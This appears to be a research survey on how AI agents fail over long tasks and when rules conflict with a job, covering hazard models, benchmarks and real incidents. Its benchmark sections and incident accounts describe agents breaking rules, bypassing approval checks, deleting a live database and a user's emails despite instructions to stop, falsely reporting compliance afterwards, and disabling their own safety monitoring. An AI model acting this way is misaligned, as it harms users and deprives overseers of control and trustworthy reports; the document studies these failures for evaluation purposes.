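Software scores fell by half, but document scores barely changed. A document task that takes a human 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, whereas a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. Human time is therefore a poor guide to the number of steps. Counting the steps an agent took can also mislead, because repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into a run of 80, as Wang and colleagues point out. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by defining a task's horizon by the steps it requires.

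To test whether success declines geometrically with task length, Khanal and colleagues treat a 5–30 minute task as twice as long as a short one, and a 30–120 minute task as four times as long. They give two examples in which success fell faster than predicted. Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of short tasks, so it was predicted to complete 33.0% of the 30–120 minute tasks, but it completed 22.2%. Mistral Nemo was predicted to complete 28.6% of the 5–30 minute tasks but completed 12.1%.

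The other results don't support the claim. At 5–30 minutes, six of the ten models did worse than predicted, one of them by only 0.2 percentage points. At 30–120 minutes, only two did worse than predicted, and Mistral Nemo itself did better, with 12.1% against a predicted 8.2%.

Average success is also higher than geometric decay predicts. Raising each of the ten models' success rates to the fourth power and averaging the results gives 45.6%, below the observed 50.5%. Raising the overall average of 76.3% to the fourth power gives only 34%, but that comparison is unfair because it pools strong and weak models. Success also didn't fall any further for tasks of over two hours, so the decline is steep at first and then levels off, which is the opposite of what faster-than-geometric decay would produce over the whole range.

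Positive correlation between errors makes joint success fall more slowly, as in the software engineering example, so it cannot account for the supposed extra decline that Khanal and colleagues use it to explain. Joint success can fall faster than geometrically only if later steps are more likely to fail even in runs that have gone well so far.

They also report that GLM-4.5 Air failed before completing the first part of the task in 1% of runs on short tasks and 25% of runs on the longest. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors, but it more likely shows that the longer tasks were harder from the beginning. A limit on how much text each run could use may also have stopped some long runs that would otherwise have succeeded.

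### The same kind of task at several lengths

Different tasks vary in difficulty as well as length, so a better test lengthens one kind of task. Mittal (2026) did this in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* with four artificial tasks of 2 to 32 steps. Models had to keep account balances, follow a variable through a series of changes, edit a string of letters, or use a tool to follow a hidden chain of links. The study covers 10,664 runs by nine models, mostly from 2024.

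Mittal compared a geometric curve, a straight line and a sudden drop for each of the 36 combinations of model and task. The geometric curve fitted best in 28, so a constant error rate is a reasonable approximation for most of these cases. However, the comparison covered only three curves and a few task lengths, so the best fit may not be a close one.

It fits badly for several of the stronger models on the hidden chain, the only task in which the agent chooses its own tool calls:

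| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |

Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% at eight steps but only 13% at 16, where a constant error rate per step would have given 76%. The scores are all multiples of one fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 runs per cell, but such a large gap is hard to attribute to chance. The steps are all of the same kind, so the error rate per step seems to rise with the number of steps. Formatting may be part of the cause, because 21% of all runs contained output that the harness couldn't read as a valid action, and this problem was more common in longer runs.

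Mittal also found that accuracy per step fell within long runs, from 58% in the first third to 44% in the last. This drop may reflect earlier mistakes carrying forward rather than more frequent new ones, because in the string-editing task one wrong edit makes every later string wrong, even if the model applies the remaining edits correctly. Mittal describes no correction for this, whereas Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by scoring only the change at each turn.

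The study's projections to other benchmarks are unreliable. Mittal takes the average reliability per step, 0.61, and says that the geometric formula gives 42% success for a task of eight steps and 24% for one of 100. But $0.61^8$ is about 2%, and $0.61^{100}$ is effectively zero. The published figures may come from averaging a separate projection for each model and task, in which case combinations with almost perfect reliability would keep the average high. Even then, the figures would combine very different agents and tasks, so they would not show how any one agent would perform on a longer task.

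Mittal presented the same operations either all in one prompt or turn by turn. Success started lower with the single prompt but declined at about the same rate. Shortening the context made the decline steeper. The number of operations therefore seems to matter more than the number of turns or the amount of text.

Lengthening a task can also make it require a new skill. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, built HORIZON, a benchmark that extends tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. They describe agents that can reliably move a single coloured cube but fail completely when a task takes three such steps. Even if each step failed 10% of the time, the product rule would predict 73% success. The longer task also requires the agent to put the steps in the right order, and in HORIZON's longer tasks, mistakes in planning and memory became the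 main causes of failure. A pass rate measured on single steps doesn't account for these mistakes.

### How the hazard can rise within a run and fall across tasks

The hidden-chain results suggest that the hazard rises during a task, while the curves that Hamilton and Ord fitted to METR's data suggest that it falls. The results are compatible because a mixture of easy and hard tasks, like the refunds in the earlier example, can make the average hazard fall even if every task gets riskier as it goes on.

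Suppose again that half of the refunds are simple and half are awkward. For the first 20 steps, the hazard, or chance of failure at each step, is 0.1% for simple refunds and 5% for awkward ones. After that it doubles, to 0.2% and 10%. At the first step the average hazard is 2.55%. After 60 steps, about 90% of the simple refunds have not failed, but only 0.5% of the awkward ones have not, so the average hazard among the remaining runs is 0.26%. The average has fallen by nine tenths, even though the hazard of every refund has doubled.

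Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, works out which kinds of hazard within a task the fitted curves can rule out. In Zhao's model, each task has a hidden difficulty $Z$, and the chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

$$p = e^{-Z(t/s)^k}$$

where $s$ sets the time scale and $k$ works like the Weibull shape, but within a single task, so the hazard rises if $k$ is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. Zhao proves that a Weibull curve with shape $\kappa$ across tasks can come from any $k$ of at least $\kappa$, if the difficulties vary in the right way. Ord's typical value of 0.6 is therefore compatible with a hazard that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. More data of the same kind would not settle the question.

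Repeated runs of the same task can help. If the runs are independent once the task is fixed, the chance that two of them both succeed is

$$p^2 = e^{-2Z(t/s)^k} = e^{-Z(2^{1/k}\,t/s)^k}$$

Succeeding twice at a task is as likely as succeeding once at an equally difficult task that is $2^{1/k}$ times as long. If the hazard is constant ($k = 1$), two successes at a one-hour task are as likely as one success at a two-hour task. If the hazard rises over time with $k = 2$, the equivalent single task is only about 85 minutes long, because the hazard keeps growing during a longer task but resets when the agent starts again.

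Zhao applied this test to two releases of METR's data. None of the main analyses gave clear evidence of a falling hazard for any model. Runs from the same batch might share a technical fault, so Zhao also compared only runs from different batches. In the older release, the results pointed to a rising hazard for all five leading models, even with this restriction. In the newer release, the restricted comparison pointed to a rising hazard for three of the five leading models that allowed it. But when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people, the result was no longer clear for any of the ten leading models.

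The test also assumes that a four-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for longer, which cannot be checked with METR's data. If a four-hour task is more than four times as difficult, $k$ will be above 1 even if nothing gets worse during the run. Zhao therefore recommends running the same task repeatedly at several lengths, with each version forming the beginning of the next. An airline could test its agent on the first five, ten and twenty steps of one awkward refund, many times each. It could also insert a mistake at a known step in some runs to see whether the agent repairs it or goes on to make more.

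## Simulated workplaces where agents must keep rules

In a workplace, breaking a rule sometimes helps an agent finish its task, which never happens in a task like keeping a running total. For example, a customer may request a refund that company policy forbids, so the agent can obey the policy only by leaving the request unfulfilled. Several research teams have built simulated workplaces to test what agents do in these conflicts, and whether finishing a task is good evidence that the agent kept the rules.

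### Instructions from real applications

Real agents' prompts are longer and contain more conditions than most test prompts. *AGENTIF* (Qi, Peng and colleagues, 2025) pairs the system prompts of 50 applications, including the coding tool Cursor, with user requests. The resulting 707 instructions average 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. None of the 15 models tested kept more than 59.8% of the constraints, and no model kept every constraint in more than 27.2% of the instructions. GPT-4o kept 58.5%, compared with 87.0% on IFEval.

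These models date from 2025 or earlier, so the totals are out of date, but the differences between types of constraint may be less so. o1-mini, the best model on individual constraints, kept 59.8% of those stated outright in a prompt but only 37.5% of conditional ones, which Qi and colleagues counted only when the condition held. Many rules in a refund policy are conditional, such as the one about passing partly flown trips to a human colleague.

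AgentIF grades one response to each instruction. The agent never has to complete a whole job, so it never reaches a point where the job conflicts with a rule.

### One rule in two places

Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) built seven fictional organisations for *Unfinished-Bench*, including a payments company, a health system and a university, with a total of 471 internal documents and 1,301 employees. A user gives the agent an ordinary assignment and leaves. In each of 97 scenarios, a rule puts one item off limits, such as a payment that lacks an approval or a set of mailboxes the company must keep for a lawsuit, and the agent cannot finish the assignment without touching it. To keep the rule, the agent must do the rest of the job, then stop and report what is missing. The colleagues who could give an approval are away, and the agent has no tool for contacting them.

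Each scenario comes in three versions:

- The user states the rule in the request.
- The rule appears only in an internal document that the request points to, and the work tools show which items it covers.
- There is no rule, and the circumstances permit the action. This version checks that an agent isn't simply reluctant to act.

In one scenario, the agent has to pay out a research grant. The procedure requires two signatures, but the payment has only one. The payment tool has an option that skips the check, which the procedure allows only for payments that the bank has returned. When the rule was in the document, Gemma 4 12B could not make the payment the normal way and tried to sign in the name of an authorised signer. The tool rejected this, and the model stopped and reported the missing signature. The harness then sent messages telling it to continue. After the second message, the model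 noted that the option was for returned payments but used it anyway. When the user had stated the same rule, the model withheld the payment through six of these messages.

The messages belong to what Lee and colleagues call the persistence condition, which imitates the common practice of instructing agents to continue until a task is done. The system prompt contains the harness's usual instructions to complete the work, and the request ends by telling the agent not to stop "until it's fully done". If the agent stops early, the harness sends it back to work, up to six times. Each message opens with a notice that it doesn't come from the user, so that the agent won't mistake it for permission. Runs without persistence have none of these features and end when the agent stops.

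A program, rather than a judge model, checks whether a run broke the rule. It inspects the tool logs and the final state of the server, and records a violation if the protected item changed. The evaluation covered twelve open models on two variants of every scenario, for a total of 13,968 runs.

| Share of runs that broke the rule | Rule from the user | Rule from the user, with persistence | Rule in a document | Rule in a document, with persistence |
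|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 4.7% | 8.5% | 32.2% | 43.6% |
| Six models with most violations | 9.0% | 15.0% | 61.0% | 80.2% |
| Other six models | 0.4% | 2.1% | 3.4% | 7.1% |

The models fall into two groups, so the overall averages describe none of them well. Two gpt-oss models, three Gemma 4 models and Muse Glimmer 30B broke document rules in 50% to 66% of runs even without persistence, while models from the DeepSeek, Qwen and GLM families did so in 0.5% to 6.2%. Size doesn't explain the split, since gpt-oss-120b broke the rule in 64.9% of runs and the much smaller Qwen 3.8 27B in 2.1%. Nor does excessive caution, since GLM 5.3 took the action in 94% of runs where nothing forbade it, more often than any other model, but in only one of the 194 runs where a document forbade it.

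Moving the rule from the user's message to a document raised the violation rate for all 12 models. Lee and colleagues conclude that agents give more weight to what arrives as an instruction. That is probably right, but in the message the user also tells the agent which items the rule covers. When the rule is in a document, the agent has to work this out from the tools, and that extra step may explain some of the increase.

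An airline's refund policy is usually in the system prompt. The experiment doesn't test rules placed there, so neither rate carries over to the refund agent. The study also excludes proprietary models and uses only one harness.

### Slips and choices

The product rule treats breaches as random slips that happen at a certain rate whenever a rule applies. Many of the breaches in Unfinished-Bench don't look like random slips. With persistence, the models broke document rules 1,016 times, and in 98.3% of these cases a tool had shown the agent the rule before the agent first used a work tool.

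To check whether agents had simply overlooked the rules, Lee and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 read the transcripts of 178 violations, all from tasks where the model being tested had kept the rule without persistence. In 87 of the 98 violations that involved a document rule, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning before acting. The most common reason agents gave for going ahead was the user's goal, which they cited in 83% of the 178 violations. In 30% they argued that an exception applied, and in 20% they assumed the tool would block anything improper.

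The judge attributed 37 of the 178 cases to a test run or a mistake. In another 29, the agent misidentified the protected item or inadvertently included it in a bulk command. In the remaining 112 (63%), the agent seems to have acted on the item deliberately, most often by using an emergency option after the normal route had failed.

The rise in violations with persistence is weaker evidence that agents chose to break rules than it seems, because persistent runs are longer and give slips more chances to occur. Among the six models with the most violations, the typical number of tool calls per run rose by a factor of about 1.6. If every call carried the same risk of a breach, the extra calls alone would have raised document violations from 61% to about 78%, close to the observed 80%. What the agents wrote and the large effect of moving a rule without changing the work are better evidence of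 choice.

The number of steps in a run matters to a tester looking for slips, but for choices the important number is how often the job and a rule conflict. A five-step run may contain such a conflict when a 200-step run does not. Making the model more accurate at each step would do little to stop it from overriding a rule it has read and understood. These breaches should be easier to find than rare slips, because a tester can create the conflict on purpose and a model prone to override the rule will do so in most runs.

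### How often would the conflict arise?

Suppose that a rule prevents full completion in a share $c$ of jobs. Let $v$ be the violation rate in those jobs and $s$ the rate in all others. Then

$$\text{share of runs with a breach} = c\,v + (1-c)\,s$$

Every scenario with a rule in Unfinished-Bench forces the conflict, so $c = 1$ and the results estimate only $v$. An airline can't use them to predict how often its agent will break a rule, because that also depends on $c$, which a benchmark built this way can't measure.

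If the conflict arose in 1% of refunds, a model with $v = 80\%$ would break a rule because of it in 0.8% of refunds. GLM 5.3, whose rate with persistence was 1.0%, would do so in 0.01%. An airline with 1,000 refunds a day would see eight breaches a day with the first model and one every ten days with GLM 5.3. The 1% conflict rate is an assumption, but an airline could replace it by counting the requests in its own records that human staff had to refuse or pass on.

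### Exceeding the user's authority

Agents also overstep when the job doesn't require it. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) develops 286 tasks from 44 documented cases in which an agent did more than its user had authorised. In one example, a user asks which emails the agent would suggest deleting, and the agent deletes some itself. In another, an agent is allowed to consult a forum about a programming error, but it posts the user's private code there. Every task can be finished within the user's authorisation, and a simulated user answers any questions the agent asks.

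Zhang and colleagues ran four models in three harnesses at two levels of reasoning effort. The agents exceeded their authority in 19.2% of 6,864 runs, with rates for individual combinations ranging from 10.5% to 26.6%. Overall, the rate was almost the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%). It also did not differ significantly depending on whether the unauthorised action did direct harm.

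GLM 5.3 had the highest rate, even though it almost never broke a rule in Unfinished-Bench. Among the many differences between the two tests, an especially relevant one seems to be that Unfinished-Bench includes a sentence somewhere that forbids the action, whereas in the authority study the agent usually has to infer the limit from what the user did and didn't ask for. A model that respects explicit prohibitions may still be poor at inferring unstated limits.

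Of the 286 tasks, 118 contain malicious instructions planted by an outsider, which is a different problem from ordinary use. Excluding these tasks would probably not lower the rate of overstepping. In 87 pairs of tasks that differed in the kind of pressure on the agent, agents overstepped in 17.6% of runs with a malicious instruction and 23.5% of runs with an ordinary pressure, such as a vague request or an authorised route that took more steps than a shortcut.

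Agents that consulted the user before finishing overstepped in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for agents that didn't. Asking may well help, but this comparison can't establish that, because a model that asks may also be more careful in other ways. The simulated user also replies whenever the agent asks and reliably refuses anything outside the agent's authority, which a busy person can't be expected to do.

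Tasks based on known failures will give agents more reason to break rules than ordinary work does, so 19.2% isn't an everyday rate either. The true rate on these tasks could also be higher, since the scoring counts only the unauthorised actions that Zhang and colleagues listed in advance.

### Does finishing the job imply keeping the rules?

If successful runs nearly always kept the rules, an airline could check that refunds came out right and worry less about how the agent produced them. Unfinished-Bench is designed so that an agent must break a rule to complete the task fully. Tests that allow an agent both to finish and to comply are a fairer way to measure how often successful runs keep the rules.

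The largest of these tests, *ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026), covers personal errands rather than office work. Its 100 tasks, such as choosing a clinic appointment or checking freight charges, are derived from more than ten million requests to AI assistants. The agent works in a folder with a median of 188 files, some of them outdated. Most tasks have separate criteria for correctness and for safety, which requires avoiding harmful or prohibited steps. In the clinic task, for example, the agent may use a private calendar entry to choose a time but must not reveal the entry in its reply.

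Twelve models in five harnesses produced 53,100 runs, of which 26,151 met every correctness criterion. Of these correct runs, 2,589 (9.9%) failed a safety criterion, compared with 21.3% of the remaining runs. The three models with the highest pass rates, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.1 Sol, failed a safety criterion in 6.5% to 7.1% of their correct runs, while DeepSeek V4 Pro did so in 20.7%. The choice of harness had little effect on safety.

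Some of the 2,589 failures are doubtful. When people reviewed a sample of the judge model's decisions on safety criteria, they confirmed only ten of 17 failures. They also overturned three of 84 passes. Because passes are much more common than failures, the two kinds of error could partly cancel out. Some safety criteria also measure completeness rather than harm. In the tasks chosen for public release, the safety criterion that agents failed most often requires a plan for a child's school pickup, and an answer that never mentions the pickup fails. Other criteria are clearly about harm, such as one in the freight task, where 40% of answers recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

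The link between success and compliance depends heavily on how a test defines success. *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) trained agents on the verdicts of a program that checks each action against a written policy. On the airline tasks of τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, nearly all successful runs were compliant. Only ten of 189 successes contained a violation when nothing blocked forbidden actions, and only one of 152 did when a checker blocked them. The benchmark counts a run as successful if the database ends in the expected state, and a forbidden change usually leaves it in a different one.

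Even there, success doesn't reliably mean that the agent followed the rules. Another model, Gemma 4 26B, broke at least one rule in 17 of its 98 successful airline runs. As in τ-bench, the database doesn't show when an agent skips a confirmation.

AgentDojo, a set of banking, travel and office tasks, separates task success from rule-following more clearly. In Yu's training runs, 71 of 570 successes contained a violation. However, 26 of the 71 were false alarms, in which the checker flagged the action the user had requested. Excluding them lowers the share of successes with a violation from 12.5% to 7.9%. Many of the runs also contained planted malicious instructions, so the figure is a poor guide to ordinary use.

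| Test | Successful runs | Share that also contained a breach |
|---|---|---|
| τ² airline, no blocking (Yu) | 189 | 5.3% |
| τ² airline, Gemma 4 26B (Yu) | 98 | 17.3% |
| AgentDojo (Yu) | 570 | 12.5% |
| ShellBench (Koc and colleagues) | 26,151 | 9.9% |
| Authority study (Zhang and colleagues) | 6,327 | 19.1% |

These tests differ too much in their models and rules to be ranked, but in all of them a tester would have had to check compliance separately from task success. In the authority study, task success did not predict compliance, since agents overstepped in about a fifth of the finished runs and about a fifth of the unfinished ones. This makes sense if overstepping mostly means doing too much, because an agent can do the assigned work perfectly and then do something beyond it.

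The reverse inference, that an agent which kept the rules also finished the job, is wrong more often. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) tested 16 systems on 555 customer-service and sales tasks with a simulated customer. In each task, the agent must pass every check on matters such as its actions, their order, its reply and the final records. In 165 tasks, some of the checks are prohibitions, such as a tool the agent must never call or a record it must leave alone.

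Across 2,640 attempts at those tasks, agents respected every prohibition in 91.2% but passed all the checks in only 66.8%. Of the 876 failed attempts, 644 broke no prohibition. An agent that did nothing would also respect every prohibition, so a high compliance rate means little unless the tester also reports the completion rate. Unfinished-Bench addresses this with its version without a rule. In that version, gpt-oss-20b took the permitted action in only 64% of runs, so some of its apparent compliance elsewhere was probably failure to do the work.

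### What agents report afterwards

A company that can't check every action may rely on the agent's own account of what it did, but in Unfinished-Bench that account was often wrong. In the final reports for the 178 violations that the judge model read, the agent claimed to have complied in 60, described the action without calling it a violation in 49, left the violation out in two, and disclosed it in 67, usually with a justification. In one run, gpt-oss-120b published a status update without the required approval, notifying more than 6,000 subscribers, and then reported that the update was still a draft awaiting approval.

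The models that broke rules most often were also the least likely to disclose their violations. The six models with fewer violations each disclosed most of theirs, though some had only a handful of cases in the sample.

A reply can also be misleading when no prohibition is involved. For four systems that Banerjee and colleagues examined closely, grading only what the agent told the customer overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points. In one run, the agent charged a $15.50 purchase twice. Its reply was acceptable and it took the expected actions in the right order, so the error showed up only in a check of the final records, where the customer had twice as many loyalty points as expected.

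## Records of failed runs and reported incidents

Experiments that set a rule against a task show how agents handle that conflict, but not what goes wrong when researchers haven't set one up. Three kinds of record help show this: failed runs that researchers have annotated step by step, instruction files and code changes from real software projects, and public reports of incidents. All three are incomplete, because the annotated runs include only failures, the project records cover only rules that leave a trace in the code, and the incident reports contain only what somebody chose to publish.

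### Ninety-five failed runs

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the three-state model of recovery, also annotated 95 failed runs of six multi-agent systems, in which several agents with different roles share a task. For each run, they recorded the earliest fault that led to the final failure, the step at which the failure became visible, and what happened in between.

An agent's mistake can come many turns before the failure is visible. Wang and colleagues give the example of a run in a simulated software company, where an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. The agent was using an administrator's account in the company chat. It renamed that account "Alex Turner" and sent its question to somebody else. For the remaining 81 turns, it reported that it was still waiting for a reply.

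In the 88 annotated runs with numbered steps, the fault occurred a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between the fault and the visible failure was 67% of the run's length. The most common fault was a wrong decision despite adequate information (42% of the 95 runs), followed by fabrication (26%), such as giving a tool a placeholder instead of a real file path. In ten runs, a managing agent passed a garbled or substituted version of the user's instructions to the agents doing the work. About half of the runs broke the task's specification.

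In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed. The agents never mentioned this evidence in 41 of those runs, and in another 19 they acknowledged it and carried on, so in 60 of the 68 (88%) no agent acted on evidence it had received. One checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or a tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response completely removed the error.

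These figures make agents look worse than they are, because the sample contains only failed runs. When an agent notices the evidence and corrects its error, the run often succeeds and is left out of the sample, so 88% overstates how often agents ignore evidence. The finding that no response removed the error is close to true by definition, because Wang and colleagues chose the fault whose consequences reached the final failure, and a fully repaired fault has no such consequences. In contrast, the agents that Duan and colleagues studied fixed about half of their errors. Ignored evidence also can't count as a warning sign of failure until we know how often it appears in successful runs.

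The 72% figure is more useful because it suggests that there was often something for a check to find. Wang and colleagues think an independent judge model reading the neglected evidence could have caught the fault in 74% of runs. Restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in only 35 runs. In the others, it would have fallen short mostly because the fault lay in the plan or the task description, so the agent would have repeated it. Nobody reran the systems with these controls in place, so both figures are estimates.

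The language model Claude did the annotation. Wang and colleagues did not measure its agreement with human annotators, but they did compare its results with existing human labels for the step that decided each failure. Claude placed the origin within one step of the human label in 52 of 88 runs. It placed the origin earlier than the label in 37 runs, as one would expect from a search for the first fault.

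Some of the failures also weren't the agents' fault. In 26 of 58 runs of the Magentic-One system, a content filter at the model provider stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of these the harness then issued a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators blamed an agent other than the coordinator in 21 of those 25 runs. The shares reported by Wang and colleagues imply that about 16 of the 95 annotated runs ended this way.

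All 95 runs come from benchmarks, mostly question answering, and in 92 of them the model did not act on any system that other people used. The runs can show how an error spreads through a run, but not what harm it causes.

### Instruction files that keep growing

Many software projects now contain a file of standing instructions for coding agents, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md. The harness loads it at the start of every session, so each line is a rule in the sense used here. Claude Code places the file directly after the system prompt and introduces it with an instruction to follow it "exactly as written", according to *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026).

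*Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?* (Chakrabarti, 2026) tracked 247,694 instructions through the history of 1,867 projects. The number of instructions in a file grew by 226% on average over its life, and the median file ended with 39. People rarely removed instructions one at a time. Two thirds of removals came in rewrites that cut at least three quarters of a file, after which the files grew faster than before.

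Older instructions were also less likely to go. Chakrabarti's explanation is that people forget why they added a line, and deleting it without knowing the reason might bring back an old problem. If the chance that anyone can still recover the reason shrinks by a constant factor with each commit (a saved set of changes), the chance of deletion at age $a$ is

$$h(a) = h_0\,e^{-ba}$$

The fitted value of $b$ is 0.222, so the chance of deletion halves about every three commits. These chances add up to a finite total however long the file lives, so some instructions are never deleted. Chakrabarti puts their share at 74.5%, excluding wholesale rewrites. With the fitted $b$, this implies that a new instruction has roughly a 6% chance of deletion at the first commit and almost none after twenty.

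Another explanation is that bad instructions are deleted early and the remaining ones are worth keeping. A mixture of easy and hard tasks can make an agent's hazard rate fall in a similar way. Chakrabarti tested one version of this explanation, and it fitted the data worse than a constant chance of deletion. People also deleted their own instructions 1.33 times as often as other people's, which fits the idea that people delete an instruction more readily when they know why it was written. The evidence is still correlational, and it doesn't show how many of the remaining instructions are unnecessary.

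A line in an instruction file, such as "Use print() for progress messages", may describe the code as it was when somebody wrote the line. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* points out that the line remains a command after the code has changed. The harness delivers it as an instruction, whereas the model sees the current code only as tool output, when the agent opens a file.

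An agent with more rules to follow has more chances to break one. Suppose a file grows from 12 instructions to 39, all of them apply to a change, and the agent follows each one 99% of the time. The product rule then gives an 89% chance of following all 12 and a 68% chance of following all 39. It is less clear whether each rule also becomes harder to follow. The experiments on single responses suggest that it does, but *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites an experiment with 1,650 coding sessions that found no statistically significant effect of file length, order or conflicting instructions on compliance. Even if the true effect is zero, the drop from 89% to 68% remains, because the calculation uses the same 99% for every rule.

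In practice most of a file's instructions have no bearing on a particular change, so the number of lines overstates the number of opportunities.

### How well coding agents follow these files

Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026), in *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, counted those opportunities directly. They matched 621 versions of instruction files with 6,541 commits that Copilot, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex had made in 268 real projects. One language model extracted the instructions, and another wrote a program to check each one. They kept an instruction in the results only if at least one commit touched a relevant type of file. That left 2,053 instructions and 18,594 checks, or fewer than three checks per commit.

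On average, agents followed an instruction in 59.8% of the commits to which it applied. Very few instructions were near that average:

| Instruction followed in | Share of the 2,053 instructions |
|---|---|
| Every relevant commit | 54.4% |
| Some relevant commits | 8.3% |
| No relevant commit | 37.3% |

Small samples explain part of the split, since about a quarter of the instructions had only one relevant commit and could score only 0% or 100%. But 86% of the instructions with at least five relevant commits were still at one extreme or the other.

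If this pattern is real, the first few commits will show most of the rules an agent breaks, and the project's owner can reword those rules or enforce them with a program.

The checking programs could also produce such a split by themselves. Voria and colleagues inspected 94 of them and found that only 67 correctly implemented their instruction. The most common error was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as a literal requirement. A program with that error tends to fail every commit, even when the agent followed the rule. The programs probably also passed some commits wrongly, because 62% of them passed a commit that contained nothing relevant to check. Voria and colleagues filtered out such commits by file type, but any that got through counted as compliance. The programs also judged whole files rather than the lines an agent had changed, so an agent could fail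 because of code that was there before it started.

The 59.8% is therefore a rough figure. It is also an average over instructions, not an all-constraints pass rate. Copilot averaged 66.0% and Claude Code 52.2%, but they worked in different projects under different files, so the comparison is not fair.

The largest gap in the data concerns rules about conduct. "Run the linter" is a clear instruction (a linter is a program that checks code for style and simple mistakes), but the finished code doesn't show whether the agent obeyed it, so Voria and colleagues had to leave such instructions out. Most of the refund agent's rules, including the one about verifying a customer's identity, are of this kind. The available evidence of agents breaking these rules in real use comes largely from reported incidents.

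### The deleted database

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with Replit, a service whose agent writes and runs code from plain-language requests. On the ninth day he found that the agent had deleted the app's live database, which held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

According to heise's *Artificial intelligence*, the agent's instructions in the project file replit.md were to make no changes without explicit permission and to show every proposed change first. Lemkin had also declared a freeze on all changes. SaaStr adds that he had given eleven separate warnings in capital letters, but The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025) mentions the eleven warnings just after a different complaint, that the agent had filled a database with fictional people.

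Fortune (2025) reported that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it unacceptable. The app used a single database for testing and live data, so the agent could reach the live records during development. The freeze existed only as text, and nothing in the software enforced it.

The cause of the agent's action is a matter of conjecture. When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had run a database command without permission because it "panicked" on seeing an apparently empty database. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* and other reports repeated the word. A language model asked such a question produces a plausible explanation, which may not be the actual cause. This agent's account was unreliable on a point that Lemkin could check, since it told him the database could not be restored and the restoration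 then worked.

It is also unclear whether the instruction was missing from the model's context or present and overridden. The agent cited the instruction afterwards, but this shows only that it had access to it by then. An override would resemble the many violations in Unfinished-Bench in which agents wrote a rule down before breaking it. Masad promised a postmortem to establish what had happened, according to NDTV.

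The damage was smaller than the headlines suggested. Lemkin described the app as a demonstration, though with real data in it, and estimated that he had lost about 100 hours of work. Replit responded by separating the development database from the live one. According to its current documentation, for most apps, agents can view live data only through a read-only copy, which protects the data even if an agent ignores its instructions. Getting the agent to obey a freeze was harder. On July 20, after the database had been restored, Lemkin wrote that the agent had broken a new freeze within seconds.

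### The deleted emails

In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, asked OpenClaw, an agent running on her own computer, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). The arrangement had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, according to *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026), but when Yue connected her real inbox, the agent started deleting emails.

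A screenshot that Willison describes shows Yue trying to stop the agent between 6:00 and 6:03 pm. She asked what it was doing, told it not to do that, told it to stop and finally wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept running commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. TechBriefly (2026) reports more than 200 deleted emails, and Goldman reports the deletion of an entire inbox. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt to delete emails.

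Yue says that her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older parts of a conversation with a summary to save space, and that the summary left out her instruction. This is plausible and would explain why the problem never appeared in the test inbox, but confirming it would require the summary that the harness wrote.

Compaction doesn't explain why the agent ignored the messages that arrived during the deletion. The harness may have held them until the agent finished what it was doing, or the model may have received them and continued anyway. The first would be a fault in the harness and the second a failure to follow instructions, so they would need different fixes.

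The weeks of successful runs on the test inbox were evidence of a low breach rate only for similar runs. If compaction caused the loss and the test inbox never triggered compaction, this failure could not have occurred there, even in hundreds of runs.

Both agents broke a rule like the refund agent's seventh, which requires an explicit "yes" before the agent acts. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reports that by October 16, 2026, OpenAI had itself published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June. Four days later, OpenAI described two more, in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) that the company had no satisfying explanation.

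### Why incidents don't give a rate

One well-documented incident is enough to prove that a failure can happen. It also gives some idea of the resulting harm, which benchmark runs in an isolated environment cannot do. It can reveal conditions that testers did not think to include, such as a database shared between testing and live use, or an inbox large enough to trigger compaction.

It can't show how often the failure happens, because nobody knows how many other runs went well. Let $N$ be the number of runs in which a rule applied, $p$ the share in which the agent broke it, and $r$ the share of those breaches that became public. The expected number of reports is

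$$R = N \times p \times r$$

Only $R$ is public. Suppose one breach in a hundred becomes known. On average, one report would then result from 1,000 runs by an agent that breaks the rule 10% of the time, or from ten million runs by an agent that breaks it once in 100,000 runs. The first agent would be unusable, and the second might well be more careful than a human employee.

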